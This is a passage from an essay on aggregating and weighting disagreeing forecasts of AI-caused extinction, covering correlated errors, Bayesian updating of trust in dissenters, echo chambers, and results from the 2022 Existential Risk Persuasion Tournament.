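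The errors of people who read the same books and use the same methods don't cancel out so well. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of n people's estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The group is therefore only as accurate as a smaller number of independent people:

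effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 88 forecasters count as | 1,000 forecasters count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, 88 forecasters count as about three independent ones, and adding more of the same kind can't raise that number above 1/r, or 3.3. If they all started from the rarity of extinction from new technologies, and that was a mistake, their average would contain the same mistake.

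A dissenter deserves more weight when the other forecasters' errors are correlated. Suppose the dissenter is as accurate as each of the 88 forecasters and makes errors unrelated to theirs. If the forecasters' errors were also unrelated to one another, the most accurate weighted average would give the dissenter about 1% of the weight. With a correlation of 0.3 among their errors, the dissenter would get 24%, and the panel would still have about three times as much. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of AI in 2100, because measuring it requires questions that have resolved.

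The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses likelihood ratios to show that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Agreement from a guru's followers adds nothing, because they repeat whatever he says. The same is true of a follower who repeats only half of what the guru says, if he does so without regard to whether it is true. Suppose an expert would predict some event 60% of the time if it was going to happen and 20% of the time if it wasn't. Her prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the ratio stays at 3 if a thousand followers repeat the prediction. It rises to 6 if a colleague agrees after checking her reasoning, provided he endorses 90% of her correct predictions but only 45% of her mistaken ones.

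Averaging can also fail when people know different things. Lewis takes an example from Hal Finney, a computer scientist. Somebody tosses two coins, and two people each see a different one. Both coins land heads, so each person says there is a 50% chance that both are heads, and the average is also 50%. But either person would have said 0% after seeing tails, so once they hear each other's answers, both can be certain that the coins are heads. A forecaster who only averages numbers misses this, which is one reason to ask people what they know as well as what they predict.

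### Finding experts without judging the question yourself

All this requires some way to decide whose opinions to pool. Goldman asks how a novice, who has no usable opinions about a subject, could choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
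- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

He thinks track records may be the best of these, because novices can often check an answer they could never have worked out themselves. Few people can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Forecasts of human extinction don't allow this, because nobody would be left to check one that came true. Forecasts about the next few years of AI can be checked, but their value here depends on whether skill at them carries over to forecasting extinction.

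Agreement and credentials are much weaker evidence when forecasters have no track record. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, since established experts give them to people who have mastered what those experts believe. Agreement is good evidence only if the people who agree are reliable and partly independent. Goldman doesn't think creationists would become more credible by outnumbering evolutionary biologists.

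People can find evidence of bias without knowing how forecasts turned out. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use that difference without understanding the drugs. But evidence of bias helps only when one side is more biased than the other, and in the dispute about AI both sides have published forecasts to defend. An essay in The Philosopher describes Nathan Ballantyne's warning that people who see bias in others may just be overlooking their own.

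Arguments can help too, though not in the way Larsen uses them. Goldman distinguishes between accepting a conclusion because you can see that the argument for it is good and trusting a person because of how she performs in a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, even a novice has some reason to think the first knows more. This evidence is weak, because practised debaters can sound better informed than they are. But Larsen could still use it by counting how many of the 17 superforecasters' published reviews respond at all to the claim that AI systems may pursue goals of their own. This version of his complaint wouldn't be circular, because someone who rejected the comparison with a new species could do the same count and get the same result.

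### Cognitive islands

Larsen isn't a novice. Goldman notes that scientists routinely use their own opinions about a subject to judge how much authority a colleague has, a practice the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. For some subjects there may be no other way to judge. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if it takes expertise to recognise expertise in it. Such a subject has no test whose results outsiders can understand, and no link to another subject that has one.

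Most subjects aren't islands. You can test a self-described expert axe-thrower by asking him to hit a target. Few people can judge a particle physicist's work directly, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality and the appreciation of art are likely islands. He calls a subject whose tests are obscure or hard to apply a "cognitive swamp", and suggests high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example.

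A complete novice can't find an expert on an island, but people with some skill can, even one better than themselves. Nguyen describes an adviser who keeps challenging his considered judgments with new arguments. After thinking them over, Nguyen usually finds them better than his own and changes his mind. He has used his own judgment throughout, yet he has good reason to think the adviser is the better judge. This is close to Larsen's idea of deferring to people whose correct arguments regularly change your mind.

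The method goes wrong if your judgment is bad enough. Suppose you rate advisers by how often they agree with you on ten yes-or-no questions. If you are right about eight, a perfect adviser agrees with you eight times and a coin-tosser about five times. You correctly rank the perfect adviser higher. If you are right about only four, the perfect adviser agrees with you four times and the coin-tosser still agrees about five times. You would then rank the coin-tosser higher, and rank someone who shares all your mistakes above both.

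What Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber can occur when you use your beliefs to choose experts, rely on those experts to check the same beliefs, and have no independent test that would reveal a mistake. People who start with mostly sound judgment choose good advisers and improve, while people who start with mostly bad judgment choose bad advisers, who confirm their mistakes and make them more confident. This can happen even if both groups are diligent and honest, and both would describe what they are doing in the same words. People with different starting points will also trust different experts, so they can't settle their dispute by appointing a panel.

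AI risk is probably a swamp rather than an island, because outsiders can check benchmark scores and short-term forecasts but people disagree about how relevant these are to extinction. An AI researcher could fall into Nguyen's trap by trusting people who take the species comparison seriously, and a superforecaster could fall into it by trusting people who start from the record of past technologies.

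In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner that Nguyen discusses, listening to everyone equally led people towards the truth only if the more confident people were also more likely to be right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs spread, whether or not they were true.

### Arguing from one view and acting on another

Birnbaum suggested arguing from your own inside view but acting in a way that at least partly reflects what other people think. Lewis recommends something similar. He distinguishes your credence "by my lights" (the probability your own reasoning supports) from your credence "all things considered" (which also takes account of other people's opinions). He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks he should reach his own conclusions about the economy independently of the consensus. But Sumner says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy, because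 an outside observer would have no reason to prefer his view to Paul Krugman's.

This allows for Larsen's worry that deference leads to cascades and loses information. Lewis shows how this can happen. Adam says 80%. Beatrice's own view is 40%, but she takes account of Adam's and announces 60%. Charlie's own view is also 40%. The average of their three independent views is 53%, but Charlie averages the 80% and 60% he hears with his own 40% and gets 60%, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. If Beatrice had announced 40%, Charlie would have got the right average, and she could still have acted on 60%.

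A reader of Lewis's essay reported simulations in which people guessed a cow's weight in turn, each combining their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more they deferred to that average, the more slowly the group approached the true weight. But individual guesses were most accurate when people gave the average a weight of about 78%, except perhaps over very long runs. In that model, the deference that makes each person most accurate also slows the group's progress, so it makes sense to keep two numbers, one that defers to other people's guesses and one that doesn't.

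A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post about when advanced AI will arrive, usually states probabilities closer to what he would believe without deferring to anyone. He does this to avoid cascades, in which forecasters copy views that were themselves copied. He admits that he can't fully separate his own views from other people's, because his come from talking to many of them. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends saying where a number came from, for example that you put your own figures into someone else's model or adopted a named researcher's estimate.

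His admission points to a weakness in Larsen's advice. People can sincerely state their own inside views and still share the same errors, because they learned from the same sources. Birnbaum made this point about the AI safety community, where, as in any group, the people around you influence your starting beliefs and which counterarguments you look for. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives the example of a post in which Yudkowsky said that humanity was almost certain to die soon. The post contained few substantial arguments but had a large effect, which the essay attributes to the weight people in that community give his opinions.

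The effective-number formula shows how much shared errors could matter on both sides. Suppose the errors of 20 AI researchers have a correlation of 0.6, and those of 88 superforecasters have a correlation of 0.3. The researchers then count as 1.6 independent forecasters and the superforecasters as 3.2. If individual members of both groups are equally accurate, and the two groups' errors are unrelated to each other, the best average gives the researchers a third of the weight. If the correlation among the researchers' errors is also 0.3, they get nearly half.

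## What probability theory allows

To decide how much weight to give a group of forecasters, you need some idea of how often they are right. You can't yet check their answer to an unresolved question, but you know what it is, and using it as evidence about their reliability isn't always circular. If a stranger tells you that Paris is the capital of Spain, you can reasonably trust him less without looking up his record. Probability theory shows when this inference is sound and what else you have to revise when you make it.

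The main tool is Bayes' rule, a procedure for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. You take the probability you gave each possibility beforehand and multiply it by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true. Then you rescale the results to add up to 100%. This raises the probability of possibilities that made the evidence relatively likely and lowers the probability of the others.

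### Counting a disagreement once

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of H, the claim that AI systems will develop goals of their own. A dissenter tells her that H is false. She thinks he is equally likely to be a good judge, who gets 90% of such questions right, or to do no better than a coin toss.

Imagine 1,000 situations like hers. H is true in 900 of them, and in 450 of those he is a good judge. Good judges wrongly deny H in 10% of the 450, which makes 45 situations. Coin-tossers deny it in half of the other 450, which makes 225. The same steps for the 100 situations in which H is false complete the table:

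| Situations in which he denies H | He is a good judge | He tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 45 | 225 |
| H is false | 45 | 25 |

He is a good judge in 90 of the 340 situations where he denies H, so her probability that he is a good judge should fall from 50% to 26%. She is right to trust him less because he disagrees with her. But H is true in only 270 of those 340 situations, so her confidence in H should also fall, from 90% to 79%.

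The next step counts his denial twice, which makes it circular, but it is tempting because the previous step was correct. She reasons that he is probably just tossing a coin, so what he said matters little. She goes back to her original 90%, weighs the same denial again using the lower trust of 26%, and gets 85%. But the 79% already allows for the chance that he is a coin-tosser. H is now 50% likely if he is a good judge and still 90% likely if he is a coin-tosser, and weighting these by 26% and 74% gives 79%.

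If she lowers her trust in him a second time for the same remark, it drops to 11% and her confidence in H recovers to 88%. After a third time, they are 4% and 89%. Someone who keeps doing this will end up at "basically no update", however much she trusted the dissenter at the start.

In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, the economists Hsiaw and Cheng call this mistake pre-screening. People judge an expert's credibility by what the expert says, then use that judgement to evaluate the same statement. Hsiaw and Cheng argue that this is why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine so often disagree about the experts as well.

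The mistake matters most when the dissenter deserves to be taken seriously:

| Trust before he denies H | Trust afterwards | Confidence in H, counting the denial once | Confidence in H, reusing the lower trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 59% | 68% |
| 50% | 26% | 79% | 85% |
| 10% | 4% | 88% | 89% |

She may apply her lower trust in him to a different question. Suppose he predicts that a company will release a new model by June, and she has no view of her own. Before the disagreement, his prediction would have moved her from 50% to 70%, but now it should move her only to 61%.

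She should also remember how she reached the 79%. If his record later shows that he is a good judge, only the first column of the first table still applies, and the probability of H drops to 50%. People who dismiss a dissenter and forget about him are unlikely to reconsider when evidence in his favour appears.

### When a denial is no evidence

The dissenter's denial is no evidence against H if he was just as likely to make it whether or not H was true, as with a neighbour who says "ten weeks" about every job. If he was even slightly more likely to make it when H was false, she should lower her confidence in H a little. For example, if he would deny H 90% of the time when it was false and 80% when it was true, his denial should lower her confidence only from 90% to 89%.

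The calculation in the table assumes that his reliability doesn't depend on whether H is true. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, think this is reasonable for most claims but mention an exception. If the claim that people suffer from confirmation bias is true, that bias makes people's testimony less reliable.

Larsen could argue that AI is another exception. If AI is going to be like a new species, people who forecast from the history of technology will fail to predict it, so they are least reliable in the case he worries about. A superforecaster could accept this conditional claim without accepting that AI will be like a new species. The argument therefore doesn't assume the answer to the disputed question, which makes it a better argument for "basically no update" than the complaint that superforecasters reason badly.

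But Larsen would still have to show that their forecasts don't respond to facts about AI, and Mayland's forecast about mathematics did respond to what Hassabis said. The argument also applies to the other side, since a warning of catastrophe isn't evidence if the person would have given it whatever AI turned out to be like.

### Repeated disagreements

Suppose she and the dissenter disagree about four more separate questions, and she is 90% sure of her answer to each. A good judge would disagree with her 18% of the time, when she is right and he is wrong (0.9 × 0.1) or she is wrong and he is right (0.1 × 0.9). A coin-tosser would disagree with her 50% of the time. Each disagreement therefore multiplies the odds that the dissenter is a good judge by 0.18/0.5, or 0.36. After five disagreements, the odds are about 0.006 to 1, so her probability that he is a good judge is below 1%.

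This calculation took it for granted that she gets 90% of such questions right. Suppose instead that her competence is as doubtful as his, so that each of them has an even chance of being a good judge or a coin-tosser. The same five disagreements now have a very different effect:

| Disagreements | Trust in him if she is certainly a good judge | Trust in each of them if both are in doubt |
|---|---|---|
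| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 26% | 40% |
| 2 | 11% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 33% |

Five disagreements make it 99.8% certain that at least one of them is tossing a coin, but they don't show which. The figures in the last column can't fall below a third, because three possibilities remain (only she is tossing a coin, only he is, or both are) and the disagreements are equally likely under each.

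She can reasonably start out trusting herself more than him if she has a reason to. Say she is 80% sure that she is a good judge and 50% sure that he is. The odds that only she is a good judge, rather than only he, are then four to one. After five disagreements, she should put her own chance of being a good judge at 67% and his at 17%. Those odds are still four to one, and would be after 500 disagreements. The disagreements don't add to the advantage she started with, which is why Elga's friends can't find out who is better at judging races by comparing their lists.

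A single resolved question can show which of them is more likely to be the better judge. In the earlier case, where both start at 50%, a good judge has a 90% chance of getting a question right and a coin-tosser has a 50% chance. If they disagree about one question and she turns out to be right, it is nine times as likely that only she is a good judge as that only he is. If all five questions resolve and she was right about four and he about one, she should be 68% sure that she is a good judge and only 0.3% sure that he is. Her own figure is no higher because a coin-tosser gets four out of five fairly often.

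### Why three judges can be better than two

People can sometimes work out who is more accurate even if no question ever resolves, but they need at least three judges. Suppose two judges answer many yes-or-no questions. Each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p and q:

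agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two judges who are right 90% and 80% of the time agree on 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%, of the questions. But that rate doesn't show which judge is right 90% of the time. It would also fit a pair who are right 98% and 75% of the time.

Now add a third judge and compare all three pairs. The calculation is easier if we convert each accuracy to an "edge", which is twice the accuracy minus one. Someone who is always right has an edge of 1, and a coin-tosser has an edge of 0. If we convert the agreement rate in the same way, the result equals the two judges' edges multiplied together:

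| Pair | Agreement rate | Product of their edges |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third cancels B's and C's edges and leaves the square of A's edge, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. B's edge is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, an accuracy of 80%, and C's is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, an accuracy of 70%. This calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers. Medical researchers use related methods to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when they have no definitive test to compare them with.

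The method needs an assumption about the judges, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates. If most of the judges are better than chance, we can rule those accuracies out. The method also needs many questions. With 100 questions, luck could easily change an agreement rate by five percentage points. If B and C agreed 57% of the time instead of 62%, A's accuracy would come out above 100%.

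Unrelated errors are the hardest condition to meet. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, B is right 70% of the time, and C just copies B. B and C then always agree, and each agrees with A 66% of the time. The calculation gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 66%, even though A is the most accurate of the three.

Applying this method to the AI dispute would require a third group that knows something about the subject but didn't learn it from AI researchers or superforecasters. All three groups would also have to answer many separate questions, but much of the present dispute is about only one or two.

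### Judging sources by what you expect to hear

*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) distinguishes two ways to estimate how reliable a source is. In outcome-based updating, you compare what the source said with what turned out to be true. The makers of a pregnancy test can do this by trying it on many women and waiting to see who is pregnant. In expectation-based updating, you compare what the source said with what you already believe. If somebody tells you that the Earth is flat, you become very slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust them. Courts often have to assess witnesses this way, because most witnesses testify about a single event and have no track record to check.

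People do seem to judge sources this way. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which participants rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they expected.

The philosopher Erik Olsson turned the method into a mathematical model. A simulated agent has a probability for some claim and a probability distribution over how accurate its source is, from always wrong to always right. After each report from the source, the agent revises both and uses the new values to assess the next report. Although each revision follows Bayes' rule, the sequence as a whole doesn't.

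In the standard version of the model, the agent starts with 50% confidence in the claim and expects the source to be right two thirds of the time. Suppose the source sends four reports in favour of the claim and then four against it. The reports cancel out, so the agent should end at 50%, but it ends at 66%. If the four reports against the claim come first, it ends at 34%. The early reports make the agent confident, so when later ones contradict them, it trusts the source less and gives the later reports less weight. An agent that never changes its level of trust returns to 50% in either case.

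Merdes and colleagues explain that the error arises because, once a report has arrived, the probability of the claim depends on whether the source is reliable. In the forecaster's case, H was 50% likely if the dissenter was a good judge and 90% likely if he wasn't. An agent that stores only one overall probability for the claim and one for the source's reliability loses this connection, so it gives later reports too much or too little weight. It could avoid the mistake by remembering every report and redoing the whole calculation each time, starting from its original level of trust, but Merdes and colleagues doubt that real people could do this.

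*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) also describes a 2018 study in which the same team tested how well the method works. In each run, a simulated agent received ten reports about one claim from one source. The researchers varied the source's true accuracy from 0 to 100% and ran every combination of settings 1,000 times. They compared Olsson's agents, which revised their trust in the source, with simpler ones that always assumed every source was right 66% of the time. The two kinds of agent were about equally accurate, but Olsson's did slightly worse when the source was much better than chance.

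Neither kind could cope with a source that was usually wrong. An agent that starts out trusting such a source believes its first reports, and later reports then match what the agent expects. Without other information, the agent cannot tell consistent falsehoods from consistent truths.

In some runs, the researchers told Olsson's agents how often claims of that type were true. This made the agents better at recognising unreliable sources, though they still made large errors in many cases. But when claims of that type were almost always true or almost always false, the agents relied so heavily on this information that they almost ignored the reports. With very reliable sources, they did worse than the agents that never revised their trust. A forecaster who is already nearly certain about AI could make the same mistake with well-informed critics.

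### What happens in groups

Hahn and colleagues then let the agents talk to one another. They simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents, all initially undecided about a single claim. In each of 50 rounds, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving evidence directly from the world. This evidence was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, depending on the run. Agents who were confident enough sometimes told their neighbours what they thought. Each agent also had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never talked to anyone.

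Again, revising trust made little difference to accuracy, but it made groups more likely to polarise. A group counted as polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure the claim was true and another was more than 99.9% sure it was false. Shadows that kept their trust fixed never polarised, but those that revised it sometimes did, even though they never communicated. Communication caused more polarisation than revising trust did, and the two together could cause more than the sum of their separate effects. Polarisation also increased with group size.

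All the agents were trying to be accurate, and they had no loyalties or reputations to protect. Those that ended up certain of a falsehood had just been unlucky with their evidence. Hahn and colleagues conclude that polarisation isn't enough to show that people are reasoning from motives other than accuracy. If they are right, polarisation over AI isn't enough for either side to show that the other is biased.

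Von Sydow and colleagues studied how such groups change over time. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents that both communicated and revised their trust moved towards the truth fastest at first. Communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some groups of revisers split into opposing camps and stayed split. An agent in one camp could decide that members of the other were usually wrong, and then treat their denials as support for its own view. Elga allows Ann to do the same when Beth disagrees with her about abortion. Treating denials as support is correct on a yes-or-no question if the other person really is usually wrong, but these agents had formed that opinion of one another without checking any outcomes.

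The simulations show that sincere people who use this method can go badly wrong, but they don't show how often real forecasters do. Forecasters can examine one another's arguments and see some of their predictions resolve, whereas the simulated agents had only assertions about one claim. Larsen relies partly on resolved benchmark forecasts, which is outcome-based updating. The simulations are relevant to the rest of his case, in which he judges superforecasters by how far their views and arguments match his own picture of AI.

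### Why agreeable sources seem reliable

By the same arithmetic, people should trust a source more when it agrees with them. If the dissenter in the first example had endorsed H, the forecaster's trust in him should have risen from 50% to 62%. After five agreements on separate questions, it would be 92%. But he could have reached that level without knowing anything about AI, by finding out what she thought and repeating it. Her calculation is correct only if he formed his opinions independently of hers.

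*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) uses this fact to explain why news outlets slant their reports. Readers who are unsure of a newspaper's quality reasonably think better of it when its reports match their existing beliefs. A newspaper that wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards those beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off, including the newspaper. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence about what happened.

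Writers on AI risk have the same reason to tell readers what those readers already believe. This can contribute to the runaway echo chambers that Nguyen describes, even if all the readers are rational.

The later paper *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows how a small bias can have a large effect. In its model, people learn about a series of issues but never find out the truth about any of them. They judge each source by how closely its reports match their own reasoning. They know their reasoning is unreliable but are sure it isn't slanted in either direction. If it is slightly slanted, they can come to trust biased sources on their own side more than accurate neutral ones.

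The effect is large because people who know their own judgement is poor don't expect even an excellent source to match it closely, so they take a slightly better match as a sign of much greater accuracy. Suppose we measure accuracy by correlation with the truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, and a person's own reasoning scores 0.1. A neutral source that scores 0.8 will have a correlation of 0.08 with her reasoning (0.1 × 0.8). A partisan source that scores 0.5 would have a correlation of 0.05 based on accuracy alone. But if her reasoning has a correlation of 0.05 with her party's position, and the source's reports have a correlation of 0.8 with it, their shared slant adds another 0.04 (0.05 × 0.8), for a total of 0.09. She divides each total by 0.1 to estimate the source's accuracy, and gets 0.8 for the neutral source and 0.9 for the partisan one.

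If her own reasoning had scored 0.5, the same slant would have raised her estimate for the partisan source only from 0.5 to 0.58. So the worse people are at judging a subject for themselves, the more a small bias distorts their choice of whom to trust. Reading sources from both sides doesn't necessarily help, because she assesses them all with the same slanted reasoning. She may also become overconfident in that reasoning.

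This effect should be strong in forecasts of human extinction from AI, since nobody has been able to test their judgement of it against outcomes. Even a modest bias can be enough for the effect to distort Larsen's opinion of superforecasters, or superforecasters' opinion of AI researchers. Gentzkow and colleagues also consider people who accept that their reasoning might be slanted, and find that the problem remains if those people allow for only a small slant.

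## What the track records show

A bias of this kind is hard to notice in yourself, but resolved forecasts can expose it, and both sides can use them under Independence. Birnbaum accepted that the superforecasters' benchmark failures counted against them but asked how much those failures should change anyone's view. We can estimate a rough answer from the results of a large tournament.

### The 2022 tournament

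The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Its 172 questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate. Some would resolve within about two years, others not until 2050 or 2100. Participants forecast over four stages, first alone and then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations.

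The superforecasters had earned the label in a 2015 study or done very well in later tournaments run by Good Judgment. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the Forecasting Research Institute, says it found its experts through advertisements, university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. She warns that the biology experts therefore don't represent their field, and the same caution applies to the AI experts. A reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Another reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. So the experts' median is the opinion of a small, self-selected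 group, not of AI researchers in general.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

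The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The extinction figures come from 88 superforecasters and only 29 AI experts. The two groups differ by a factor of eight for 2100 but by a factor of 200 for 2030, which suggests that they disagree partly about when any danger would arrive. The smallest numbers deserve little trust because, in a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. One of its staff thought that the question format would affect practised forecasters less, but nobody had tested this.

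Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the institute rewarded participants for accurately predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say, a method it calls reciprocal scoring. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Both figures are far below their groups' medians. Hadshar says this would justify giving more weight to low forecasts if people who predict others' opinions well also predict the distant future well, which nobody has established. She adds that superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Reciprocal scoring also can't reveal a mistake that most forecasters share, because it compares them only with one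 another.

People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for disease and nuclear war. Larsen attributes the superforecasters' low estimates to their ignorance of AI, but knowing how companies train AI systems is no reason to give a higher risk for nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI risk may therefore come from how readily people expect disasters in general. But someone who expects powerful AI might also expect it to make weapons more dangerous, so the pattern doesn't rule out Larsen's explanation.

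### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's paper found that the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a gap small enough to be luck. In a class of 100, that is roughly the gap between the middle person and someone seven places higher. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the third-worst person in that class. So both groups had skill, but their overall scores give no reason to prefer one to the other.

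Typical individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who habitually expects little change will score well on such questions without necessarily understanding them.

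The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That gain was more than five times as large as the gap between the groups, so for these questions, pooling many people's forecasts mattered much more than which group they came from. Even the pooled forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that trends would continue, and there was only weak evidence that they were more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

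Four of the resolved questions concerned what AI systems could do. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
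| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On every question, both groups were too slow, and the superforecasters were slower than the experts. This confirms Larsen's complaint about their record.

On climate technology, unlike AI, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. By 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Different experts answered the climate and AI questions, but both groups expected technology to move faster than the superforecasters did. Part of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect fast change,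 which happened to be right in that field.

### How far the AI results should move you

The ratios in the table are likelihood ratios. The MATH result, for instance, was 2.3 times as probable on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, we could multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who began with no preference between the groups would then be about 98% sure that the experts' AI forecasts were the ones to rely on. But the four results weren't independent. Similar AI systems took all four tests, and anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have been wrong about all of them. If the results count as a single surprise, the combined ratio should be about the average of the four, which is 2.8 (the geometric average, since the ratios multiply). If they count as two separate surprises of that size, it should be about 8.

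Suppose a forecaster follows Birnbaum's advice and starts close to the superforecasters, giving them 90% of the weight and the AI experts 10%. Suppose too that she thinks whoever is right about benchmarks is equally likely to be right about extinction. Her forecast changes as follows:

| How she counts the four results | Likelihood ratio | Weight left on the superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
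|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing them | 1 | 90% | 0.6% |
| One surprise | 2.8 | 76% | 1.0% |
| Two surprises | 8 | 53% | 1.6% |
| Four surprises | 65 | 12% | 2.7% |

There is some reason to count the four results as more than one piece of evidence. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU had turned out much too low by the summer of 2022, just as the tournament was starting. Participants could have learned from that miss, but they underestimated the same two benchmarks again. Still, the four results have so much in common that a ratio between 3 and 8 seems more reasonable than 65.

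Even 65 wouldn't take her above 3%, because she is only mixing the two groups' forecasts. Members of Larsen's team give 10 to 30%, which is well above that. The superforecasters' mistakes can justify trusting the tournament's AI experts more, but not trusting somebody whose forecast is three to ten times as high as the experts'.

The table is also generous in assuming that skill carries over from benchmarks to extinction. Someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and right about how dangerous it will be, or the reverse. After the tournament, the institute asked some questions that help to separate the two. Participants had to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, meaning roughly AI that is cheap and able enough to replace human labour entirely. These are the medians of those who answered:

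| Assumption | Period for extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | By 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070 | By 2200 | 3% | 7% |

Without any assumption about AGI, these experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is about nine times the superforecasters'. It is six times as high if AGI arrives by 2070, and little more than twice as high if the deadline for extinction is also extended to 2200. Much of the original gap therefore seems to be about timing, which is what the benchmark results bear on. A reader who concludes that superforecasters are badly wrong about the speed of AI can correct for this using the superforecasters' own conditional forecasts. If AGI arrived around 2030, it would have seventy years to cause extinction by 2100, so a sensible estimate of their view would fall between their 1% for 2100 and their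 3% for 2200.

This is several times the superforecasters' published figure of 0.38%, so Larsen is right that nobody who expects AGI soon should take that figure at face value. But the corrected figure is still far below his team's. To discount it too, he needs evidence that superforecasters misjudge what happens after AGI arrives, and none of the 38 questions was about that.

The institute also found that individuals' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100, across various long-term risks. So you can't use the short-run scores to choose which extinction forecast to believe. But these scores combine questions about hydrogen prices with questions about AI, so they are only a crude test of Larsen's claim that a track record should come from the domain in question.

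The scores may also be uninformative for a more fundamental reason. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most convinced of the danger from AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If the most and least worried participants expected much the same events by 2025, the likelihood ratio between their views would be about 1 whatever happened, so the outcomes could not show which group was right about 2100.

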